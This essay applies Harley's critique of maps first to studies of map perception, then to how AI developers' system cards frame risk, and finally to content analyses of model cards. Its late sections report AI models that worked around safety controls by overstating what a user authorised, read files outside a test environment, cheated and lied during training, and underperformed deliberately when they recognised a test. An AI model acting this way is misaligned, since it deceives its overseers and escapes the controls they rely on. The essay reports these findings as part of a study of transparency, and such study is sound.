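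Nobody could randomly assign people to grow up with one map or another, so none of these studies did. They partly get around this by looking for a particular pattern of errors that people who had absorbed the Mercator map should make, which doesn't require a comparison group. But most people today have seen several world maps. In the 2017 study, 68% of the American students and 78% of the Belgians named Robinson as the most familiar. The tests therefore don't show how Mercator affected nineteenth-century readers who rarely saw any other projection, and Harley's claim about European superiority was largely about those readers.

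### Directions

Montello and Battersby (2022), in *Another Look at the “Mercator Effect” on Global-Scale Cognitive Maps*, repeated the area task at two universities and again found no effect. They added a task in which people pointed from their home city towards other cities around the world "as a jet would fly", and these answers did show the influence of Mercator or a similar rectangular map.

The shortest route between two places on a globe is usually a curve on a Mercator map. A jet from London to Los Angeles sets off to the north-west and passes over southern Greenland, but a straight line on the map leaves London heading slightly south of west. People who trust the map will point along the straight line.

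Montello and Battersby concluded that people hold separate beliefs about areas and directions, which need not agree, rather than a single mental map of the world. That would explain how a person can know that Greenland is fairly small and still point the wrong way to Los Angeles, but not why the map affected one belief and not the other. A likely reason is that people can learn about size from other maps, lists of countries and general knowledge, while few ever have to think about which way a jet goes. If so, a map has the most influence when its readers have no other source of information.

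### The "Correct the Map" resolution

On 4 September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted the "Correct the Map" resolution by 164 votes to one, with six abstentions. Togo had introduced it for the African states. According to the United Nations, it encourages governments, schools, international organisations and technology companies to use Equal Earth, a 2018 projection that preserves relative areas, or another equal-area map whenever relative size matters. It also encourages them to teach the limits of flat maps. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't ban Mercator.

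The evidence is stronger for some of its supporters' claims than for others. Mercator shrinks Africa relative to northern lands as a matter of geometry. The resolution also holds that this distortion has contributed to the "symbolic minimization" of Africa and to an unbalanced view of the world. If that means people think Africa is smaller than it is because they have seen Mercator maps, the worldwide test counts against it. People did underestimate Africa's size relative to Europe's, which is probably the comparison campaigners care about most. But their other errors don't match Mercator's distortions, so replacing the map might not correct this one.

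"Symbolic minimization" could also mean that drawing a continent too small is disrespectful, whether or not it misleads anyone. No experiment on beliefs could refute that claim, and it is a good reason to prefer another map.

Robert Dussey, Togo's foreign minister, went much further, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *General Assembly* debate. He argued that more accurate maps lead to a fairer understanding of peoples, which leads to respect and peace. None of the studies of Mercator comes close to testing this. The best-supported part of the resolution is its less noticed call to teach what flat maps distort, since flat maps do seem to cause people to get directions wrong. Switching to the Equal Earth projection would not correct those errors, because it is also flat.

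The United States cast the only vote against the resolution and called the initiative part of a radical ideological project. Ukraine supported accurate areas but abstained over borders, which mapmakers still have to choose even when every area is right. It could not accept how Equal Earth maps already in circulation showed Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation. The European Union supported the resolution but said it was not endorsing the maps on the Equal Earth website.

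### Counts and rates in Georgia

The strongest experiment on maps and beliefs concerns COVID-19. In spring 2020, the health department of the US state of Georgia published a dashboard map that coloured each county by its number of confirmed cases. Engel, Rodden and Tabellini (2022), in *Policies to influence perceptions about COVID-19 risk*, objected that such a map is hard to tell from a population map. Counties around Atlanta had the most cases largely because they had the most people, while the virus was spreading fast in the rural south-west, where officials had traced a large outbreak to a funeral in Albany.

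Two invented counties show the difference. The last two rows use the colour bands from the maps in the experiment, which showed Georgia on 19 May 2020:

| | City county | Rural county |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases | 2,000 | 300 |
| Cases per 100,000 people | 200 | 1,500 |
| Band on the map of counts | Middle of five | Lowest |
| Band on the map of rates | Second lowest | Highest |

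The city county has nearly seven times as many cases, but a random resident of the rural county is seven and a half times as likely to be a case. A map of counts and a map of rates would both be correct. A resident who wants to know how risky it is to go to church needs the rate. An official sending out test kits or hospital beds also needs the count, because 2,000 patients need more beds than 300.

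The state's map also divided the range of county case counts into equal bands and moved the bands as cases rose. On 16 March the lowest band stopped at one case, and by 19 May it ran up to 760. A rural county could go from one case to several hundred and keep the palest colour, so a regular visitor would have seen very little change. After criticism from public health experts, the department added a link on 12 April to a map of rates but kept the counts on the dashboard itself.

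Engel and colleagues surveyed 1,751 Georgia residents between 12 and 19 June 2020, choosing them to match the state's population by age, gender, region and rural or urban residence. They showed each person either the count map or the rate map, chosen at random, and then asked about the virus. Two-thirds of respondents had already consulted the state's maps, and more than 95% had at least a good idea of where their county was. The researchers compared people within the same county so local conditions could not explain the results.

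Of those who saw the count map, 53.2% thought COVID was mostly or somewhat more an urban problem, compared with 44.5% of those who saw the rate map. This gap of almost nine percentage points was about as large as the gap between men and women or the one associated with being a Democrat. It appeared inside and outside Atlanta, and among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

The rate map also made people more worried about the spread of infection in Georgia, by a little over half a point on a ten-point scale. Its effect on people's worry about catching the virus themselves depended on where they lived. In Atlanta and around Albany, which were dark on both maps, the choice of map made no difference. In the rest of the state, where a county might be pale on one map and dark on the other, people who saw the rate map were almost half a point more worried. This is good evidence that respondents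 noticed what the map showed about their own area. If the rate map had merely looked more alarming, people in Atlanta should have been more worried too.

Opinions about policy changed much less. Georgia's governor had recently let gyms, restaurants and tattoo parlours reopen, and the researchers combined four questions about reopening into one index. The rate map made people more cautious by about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with a gap of a full standard deviation between Democrats and Republicans. Only Republicans' views changed.

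Finally, the researchers asked how important it was to wear a mask, wash hands and see less of family and friends. They found that the map had no effect on the answers. They didn't check what people actually did, but if the map didn't change what people said they ought to do, it is unlikely to have changed their behaviour.

The effect was largest for beliefs about the fact the map displayed and disappeared for personal conduct, roughly as one would expect from the distinction between beliefs and decisions. Respondents saw the map only once and answered immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the effect would have faded in a week or grown over months of daily viewing. They were also private citizens, unlike the legislators who took part in another map experiment.

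The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the choice between counts and rates, because the count map used equal steps and the rate map did not. The maps also gave the same information only to a reader who knew the population of every county. This makes the Georgia result a case of emphasis framing rather than equivalence framing, and closer to a safety document that reports a percentage without the number of requests behind it.

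In Georgia, one presentation suited the question respondents were asked better than the other, and people who saw it formed a more accurate belief. Critics of maps usually look for presentations that mislead, but here framing corrected a mistake, or at least prevented one. The count map happened to suit a governor who wanted to reopen businesses, because it made most of the state look safe. But Engel and colleagues offer no evidence that the department chose it for that reason, and anyone with a list of cases and little time would map counts first.

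### Which side is winning

Election maps raise a similar problem because they colour areas of land, whose size doesn't reflect the number of voters. Sobczak and Gołębiowska (2025), in *Evaluation of persuasiveness of selected map designs for presenting dominance of phenomena*, showed 151 people maps of two topics, each with two categories. One category led clearly on the map of ethnic groups (62.8% to 37.2%) and narrowly on the map of a presidential election (51.03% to 48.97%). Participants had to say which category was ahead and by how much.

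Some of the maps coloured each area by its local winner, and for these the size of the areas mattered. Suppose a district consists of a city with 60,000 voters, 70% of whom back the Blue candidate, and four large villages of 10,000 voters each, where 60% back Red. A map of municipalities shows four red areas and one blue, which makes Red look stronger than it is. But Blue has 58,000 of the 100,000 votes, so a map of districts colours the whole area blue and hides Red's support.

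Sobczak and Gołębiowska's *So who wins on this map?* reports that when a category led in large, thinly populated areas, participants saw its dominance more clearly on maps with the smallest units. Larger units spread a category that was concentrated in a small area and made it look more dominant. Maps that showed percentages by depth of colour gave people a better idea of the overall result than maps that showed only winners, and people preferred them. The colour scale made no difference to which side people thought was ahead, but one running from light to dark conveyed the size of the lead better than one with two contrasting colours.

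Sobczak and Gołębiowska asked people to read a result off a map, and some designs made them read it wrongly. The study shows that fairly technical choices, of the kind that Harley grouped under internal power, can change how readers answer a simple question. The paper's conclusion that design can turn maps into tools for shaping public opinion goes further than the experiment supports, since a voter who already knows who won the election will not change their mind because the map is mostly red.

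### Maps that admit uncertainty

Harley thought that even an open statement of error helps a mapmaker claim authority. An experiment from Arizona State University bears directly on that idea, though it studied trust in general. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 Americans online and showed each six maps of the United States, on topics such as binge drinking, housing and crime. The size of each circle on a map represented a state's figure. The circles were all sharp for 82 participants and blurred for the other 79, with more blur where the estimate was less certain. Everyone then rated each map on twelve adjectives, including "accurate", "reliable" and "honest".

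People trusted the blurred maps less. The odds of giving a higher rating were 0.37 times those for the sharp maps. If half of the people who saw a sharp map rated it above some level, about 27% of those who saw a blurred one would. The paper says people were 62.8% less likely to give a higher rating, but that figure is the drop in odds, so the wording overstates the drop in probability.

Trust fell much further when the map showed moderate or high uncertainty for most states. When most states had low uncertainty, ratings were somewhat lower than for the sharp maps, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" fell most, while those for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. Readers seem to have doubted the data without thinking any worse of the mapmaker.

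People who saw the blurred maps didn't think any better of the mapmaker either, which is a problem for Harley's view. If admitting error were an effective way to claim authority, the blurred maps should at least have seemed more honest. But one experiment with one kind of blur can't rule out that other admissions of error work differently. A margin of error in small print, for example, might reassure people because it looks scientific.

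Readers who learn that most of the figures on a map are unreliable should trust it less, so the loss of trust does not mean that the communication failed. Participants adjusted their trust to the amount of blur, but the researchers had assigned the uncertainty levels artificially and could not test whether people lowered their trust by the right amount. The loss of trust does give mapmakers with weak data a reason to leave the uncertainty out, and a reader who sees only the sharp version cannot tell that it is missing. In ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust, but new research shows it makes people* (2026), Srivastava said that there is "no reward" for including uncertainty when it reduces trust.

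## A close reading of system cards with Harley's method

A developer with unwelcome results faces much the same temptation as a mapmaker with uncertain data, and it has more places to put those results because a system card can run past 200 pages. Harley's six steps help outside readers ask what the developer decided and what else it could reasonably have done. Three releases from autumn 2026 are close enough in date to compare: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (along with Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

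### Which risks get a chapter

The three companies categorize dangers differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Manipulation is not one of its three categories. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and misalignment in its chapter on catastrophic risk, and hacking in a separate chapter.

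The space they give to each subject varies too. Google spends about 15 pages assessing manipulation and seven assessing cyberattacks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic covers covert influence campaigns, the nearest equivalent to manipulation, in about two pages, and hacking in 14. It gives 27 pages to the model's welfare, four to users' mental health and two to child safety. Page counts are a crude measure, because a decisive test may take only a paragraph to report. Still, no heading in Anthropic's table of contents mentions energy use, copyright or jobs. These subjects are missing because they fall outside what the company means by safety, not because anyone has hidden them. Readers pick up that definition from the table of contents without seeing an argument for it, which Harley would have called internal power.

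Google DeepMind explained part of its method in its safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. It chose its weapons scenarios from published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its staff's judgement. It then estimated the harm from each to decide which to put first, and called those estimates "highly uncertain".

A developer also selects which version of a model to test. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model can do at all, and others on Fable 5.1, the same model with the safeguards that the public gets, and it labels which is which. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting in use and capabilities at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, since most people use the lowest setting and a dangerous ability should be easiest to detect at the highest. But because the two sets of results come from different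 settings, a reader can't combine them to learn how often the model misbehaves at the highest setting.

### What is missing

Training data was one of the nine sections in Mitchell and colleagues' model card. Anthropic's account of it for Mythos 5.1 takes up less than a page and describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't state how much virology the training data included. *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the Mythos 5 launch in June, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Google has moved slightly towards openness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and that Google hopes the detail about training data will help other developers.

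Some gaps are visible. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google kept mentioning tests it had learned a lot from while in effect telling readers "we are not going to tell you the results". He found several instances of this in Anthropic's much longer card. Anthropic's current verdict about misalignment rests on its August risk report, which it published with parts blacked out. There are sound reasons to withhold some of this information. For example, a full account of which steps towards a pathogen a model gets right would help someone trying to make one.

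Marked gaps are fairer to readers than unmarked ones, because readers at least know there is something to ask about. Andrews's objection to Harley, that a blank space on a map may conceal nothing, doesn't apply to a blacked-out paragraph. But outsiders can't judge whether security was the real reason for the redaction.

The largest omission is an entire model card. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, though it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one. Google published a card later that month, after many people had begun using the model.

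### One word for a risk

Anthropic sums up its evidence on misalignment, which fills dozens of pages, in a word or two. Between June and September 2026 its executive summaries gave these verdicts:

| Date | Model | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Very low" |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | "Very low", though higher than for earlier models |
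| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Still "low" |

The qualification in the July entry comes from the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. In both middle rows, the label had stayed the same although the risk had risen. Georgia's COVID map hid rising case counts in a similar way. Suppose "very low" meant any chance below one in 1,000. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,100, which is about 90-fold, would leave the label unchanged, but a further rise of about a fifth, to one in 900, would change it. The summaries don't define the labels numerically, so readers can't tell whether September's increase was large or small.

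Unlike the Georgia health department, Anthropic flagged the two increases. But an error in a label can still obscure an increase. Anthropic first printed "low" in the June card's summary and later corrected it to "very low". A reader comparing the uncorrected version with September's card would have found the same word for a risk that Anthropic thought had grown.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a close reading from June 2026 of eight release documents by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a useful test for such verdicts. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to some account of the remaining risk. If a step is missing, even a candid and detailed document may leave readers with little more than the company's own judgement. An example is OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6's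 safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", which readers cannot assess without knowing how much risk is left and how much OpenAI would have accepted.

### Thresholds as a classification

Capability thresholds are the main classification in these documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds as the levels at which a model without extra safeguards could pose severe risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

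OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's hacking abilities the strongest of any model it had released, but its executive summary assigns them no level. A legislator who compares the two summaries sees an alarming grade for one company's model and none for the other's. That difference comes from how the companies classify their models and doesn't show which model is better at hacking.

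Developers also have discretion over how they classify results near a threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a high score on an easy test proves little, though a low score would have been good evidence that the model lacks the skill. But the result also means that the test can no longer rule the skill out. Anthropic could just as accurately have described it that way, and a cautious regulator would probably have preferred that description.

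### What comes first

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the most important things to know about the launch of Astra, starting with the model's Critical rating. Campus Technology also put the rating in its headline, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the same model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, and includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, among its achievements. A security official could therefore learn of Astra's exceptional hacking ability from OpenAI as a warning, while a buyer could learn of it as a selling point.

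Anthropic's documents for Opus 5.5 differ in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) begins its discussion of safety with the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. But the executive summary of the system card reports that, among the models Anthropic compared as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Even there, this result comes in the second half of a sentence, after the statement that Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work.

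The executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card omits three topics covered much later in the text: Anthropic's review of how often the model's reasoning during training referred to whoever was grading it (from page 97), its review of cheating and lying in training exercises (from page 103), and the possible blind spots of the behavioural audit (page 106). The summary does mention the model's feelings about being consulted. A summary has to leave most things out, so whether these omissions were a bad decision depends on what the reviews found. An auditor would still want to read page 106 before relying heavily on the behavioural audit.

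Google states its conclusions in the headings of the Gemini 4 report. One line in the contents reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next finding is that people remain involved as parts of the work become automated. Putting conclusions in the contents helps hurried readers, but it also means that anyone who opens the file sees Google's interpretation before any evidence.

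### The previous model as the yardstick

Most results in these summaries compare the new model with an earlier one from the same company. OpenAI calls Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A developer with several product lines can usually find a predecessor that the new model beats, although Anthropic also named the one that Mythos 5.1 did not beat.

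There are good reasons for the habit. Customers want to know whether to upgrade, and a score on an unfamiliar test means little without another to compare it with. But small losses can build up unnoticed. If a model has five successors and each gives 10% more harmful answers than the one before, the last gives 61% more than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), though every card could truthfully describe a slight decline. Anthropic has already described two consecutive drops in its models' harmless response rate as slight.

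Verdicts can also depend on earlier verdicts. Anthropic supported its conclusion about Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk. This argument is reasonable if the judgement on Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to Opus 5. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz titled the corresponding section "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", where "delta" means a change from a previous value. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* mentions hallucinations and occasional slowness in its limitations section, then refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

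A fixed reference point, such as a model from two years earlier, would reveal a slow decline. But it would also become outdated, because developers keep replacing their tests. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the card saying that it had updated some of the alignment tests, with Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, so a developer that wanted a long-run baseline would have to keep running tests it had otherwise abandoned.

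### Bars and axes

No one has shown that the best-known visual distortion in an AI launch was deliberate. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 included a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The older o3 model had scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but their bars were the same height. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning was labelled 52.8% but was taller than o3's. On a second slide, about how often models deceive users in coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labelled 47.4%.

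Viewers noticed the chart errors within minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them a "mega chart screwup" and pointed out that the charts in the written announcement were correct. Those charts put GPT-5's rate of deception at 16.5%. He later told users on Reddit that tired staff had made the mistakes while working late.

The errors did not consistently favour GPT-5. The first slide hid o3's 124% lead over GPT-4o and made GPT-5 look better against o3 than it was. On the second, the false label tripled GPT-5's reported rate of deception, which does not fit well with the theory that the company was distorting charts in its own favour. Viewers could catch both errors because OpenAI had printed numbers next to the bars, and the bars did not match them.

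Harley's method is more useful for charts in which everything agrees. Take the harmless response rates on Anthropic's consumer website, 98.54% for Opus 5 and 98.79% for Opus 4.8, and draw them on a chart ten centimetres high:

| What the chart shows | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, axis from 0 to 100% | 9.85 cm | 9.88 cm |
| Harmless responses, axis from 98 to 99% | 5.4 cm | 7.9 cm |
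| Failures, axis from 0 to 2% | 7.3 cm | 6.1 cm |

All three charts are accurate. On the first, the difference is a quarter of a millimetre, which nobody would notice. On the second, the new model looks far worse. The third shows the ratio of the two failure rates correctly and is probably the best for someone who cares about harm.

Companies also correct figures after publication. OpenAI removed a comparison plot from the Astra card "to reduce confusion", according to the card's change log. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a figure that had shown scores from the wrong set of puzzles. It also admitted that it had misdescribed the model's training, which had included the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, as well as the public training questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on. Change logs are better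 than silent revision, though they do little for people who read the news stories on the first day.

### What the law asks for

External power, in Harley's sense, is fairly easy to find in AI. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI discloses this in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Governments have also started to prescribe what safety documents contain. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy rules that include California's law and the EU's code.

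| | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Independent experts whom the EU's AI Office appointed, with comments from about 1,000 participants, developers among them | State senator Scott Wiener, drawing on a report by experts whom the governor had convened | Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes; the governor then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's text |
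| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| What a large developer reports on a new model | How the model works, how the developer assessed and reduced severe risks, why it accepts what remains, and outside evaluators' reports | Intended uses and restrictions, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Much the same as in California |
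| In force | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU code is the most demanding about content. A developer that signs it has to describe the conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It also has to include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the company can't pick its best examples. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training data, on a form written by the European Commission.

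California law allows a company to put the required information in a system card. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that removes material for security or to protect trade secrets must describe, as far as those concerns permit, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't specify where in a document the risk summaries should appear, what to compare them with, or whether to count successes or failures, so nearly all the choices in the sections above would be legal.

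Private organisations write some of the forms as well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released a template for the safety framework that the EU code requires, and gave up its copyright so that any company could use it. The template's headings range from how to identify risks to what a report on a model should contain (METR, 2025). METR's own findings reach the public partly through developers' cards. It drafted a summary of its tests on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of its page, and added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds (METR, 2026). In its executive summary, Anthropic wrote only that external testing was "consistent with" its own determination. Both statements can be true, but readers who see only Anthropic's may think the tests were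 an independent check on the threshold.

### The dispute over a standard layout

Many of the problems described so far would be less serious if every developer had to fill in the same form. Overseers could compare models if all companies reported failures per thousand requests, at the same settings, alongside results for the same reference model. Omissions would also be easier to spot, because readers would see an empty space under "training data", whereas in a free-form card they have to notice that the subject never came up. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how weak voluntary promises can be.

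Harley's work suggests a case against standard codes. Once French mapmakers had the 1721 code of signs for noble ranks, nobody needed to ask whether maps should show rank. The EU code does something similar by naming four severe risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google assesses exactly these four in its Gemini 4 report. It had covered some of them before the code existed, so the code can't fully explain the match. Still, a list like this guides how a company spends its testing budget, and it makes a report that covers those four risks look complete.

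California's definition is more precise. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that worsened the depression of thousands of users, one conversation at a time, would fall outside this definition, so a company could comply fully with the law and leave such harm out of its report. Legislators had to draw a line somewhere, but a reader of the report sees only the risks that the definition covers.

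This objection is right about what standards do, but it doesn't favour leaving developers free, because the company whose model is under review would then choose the categories. A public body at least makes the choice once, in a text that critics can read and attack. The sensible compromise is a short compulsory core with fixed units, free space for everything else, and a duty to explain each empty box. That wouldn't make results fully comparable, because two companies can both report failures per thousand requests but use requests of very different difficulty. Regulators would also need to standardise at least some of the tests, and developers would then have an incentive to train for them.

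### Admissions and what outsiders do with them

System cards admit more than advertising usually does. In the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, that it had sometimes worked around safety controls by overstating what a user had authorised, and that it had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic did soften the second finding by reporting that it occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions without saying how many were monitored; 0.01% of ten million completions would be a thousand cases. But it could have left the finding out of the summary.

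Under Harley's view that candour is another way to claim authority, an admission and a boast are equally good evidence of persuasion. But their consequences differ, because other people can use an admission.

In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's usefulness for building rival language models, with safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". Within an hour after the card appeared on the forum Hacker News, a reader copied the passage into the discussion. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which routes such requests to an Opus model. The timing doesn't prove that complaints caused the change, but users could hardly have complained about a hidden safeguard if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

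The strongest case is a smaller document, the model card that OpenAI published in November 2026 when it released a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. Companies, charities and investigators use such classifiers to filter uploads and to decide which reports to examine first. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says the field had relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, co-wrote the article.

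OpenAI broke its results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups it reported. The gap looks even worse when the figures are given as miss rates. The signal missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, about two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

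Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to investigate the cause. They say an organisation that uses the classifier can use the card to decide where to set the alert threshold and when to call in a human reviewer, and that researchers and funders can learn from it where the work is most needed. They add that other kinds of image recognition became less biased after outsiders reported similar gaps.

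The card is itself selective in Harley's sense. The article notes that OpenAI used US racial categories, which don't measure how a person looks, so the figures don't show whether skin tone or something else about the images caused the misses. The card was still useful, because the categories were good enough to reveal a large failure. Publishing it may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The makers of competing classifiers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better, and critics can quote only OpenAI's figure of 61.3%. Rodriguez and colleagues list the fear of criticism and liability among the main obstacles to openness, and requiring every maker to publish would at least spread that risk evenly.

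### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

A language model may act differently when it recognises a test, which is why Google's report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on weapons. A developer can therefore report every result faithfully and still describe how the model behaves in tests rather than in use. Harley's critique doesn't really address this problem, because it was about the choices mapmakers make, and a hill doesn't change shape when someone surveys it.

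The developer also built the model that the card describes. It can retrain the model after a bad result or add a safeguard before publication, whereas Rocque could not improve the streets around St Giles by surveying them again. A card may therefore look reassuring because the company fixed the problem. A reader who suspects that a card is too flattering has to consider that the model may deserve it, and the text alone is little help in deciding.

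Maps can also be checked against known facts, such as the real area of Greenland. Nobody knows the true probability that Mythos 5.1 will contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can say how much calling it "low" distorts it.

Close reading can't show what readers believed either. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5, for example, puts an unwelcome result in the second half of a sentence. That wording is compatible with a legislator's aide missing the result, concluding from it that the model is dangerous, or trusting the company more for mentioning it.

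## Counts of what safety documents report and omit

Researchers have to look for the same things in many documents to learn how common a habit such as soft wording is, because a close reading of a few system cards can't show that. Social scientists call this method content analysis.

### How to count a document

The method starts with a coding scheme, which is written rules for sorting passages into categories or scoring them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, applied one to 186 reports that developers had published with new models. They scored each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. On each topic, a report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

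A scheme is of little use if two people apply it differently, so a second coder scores some or all of the documents without seeing the first coder's answers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, had two people make each of 1,300 yes-or-no judgements, and they agreed on 89.4% of them. That figure flatters the scheme a little, because two people who were guessing would often agree as well. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

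κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both scorers said yes 41% of the time, the average in the final scores, they would agree by chance in 0.41² + 0.59², or about 52%, of cases. κ would then be roughly 0.78, which most researchers would accept. But high agreement shows only that the rules are clear, and scorers can still count the wrong things when following them.

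The large counts so far have mostly recorded whether a topic appears. Coders can also record which topic comes first, what share of the words it gets, which older model the developer chose for comparison, and how many caveats in the body of a document reach its summary. Suppose the body of a model card contains 60 favourable findings and 40 unfavourable ones, and the summary repeats 15 of the favourable findings (25%) but only four of the unfavourable ones (10%). The same gap across dozens of cards would be fair evidence that the selection favours developers, provided the coders had also rated how important each finding was.

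### Thirty-two thousand model cards

The biggest count is now mainly of historical interest. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model, as it stood on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 74,970 models there, 32,111 had a card. That is only 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. These are the shares of cards that had each section:

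| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had made a model but rarely where it failed. After adjusting for model type, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by almost 0.3. These omissions don't necessarily mean that anyone was hiding failures, since the average card was 191 words long and many of the 6,392 accounts behind the cards probably belonged to students and hobbyists who had never tested their models properly.

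A program searched the cards for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, and no human coder read the cards. Of the 639 environmental sections it found, 542 came from automated model-building tools that had filled in a standard template. Without those, the share of cards with an environmental section falls from 2.0% to 0.3%. A filled-in section may therefore show only that the software completed it by default, although such defaults are also an easy way to get more sections filled in.

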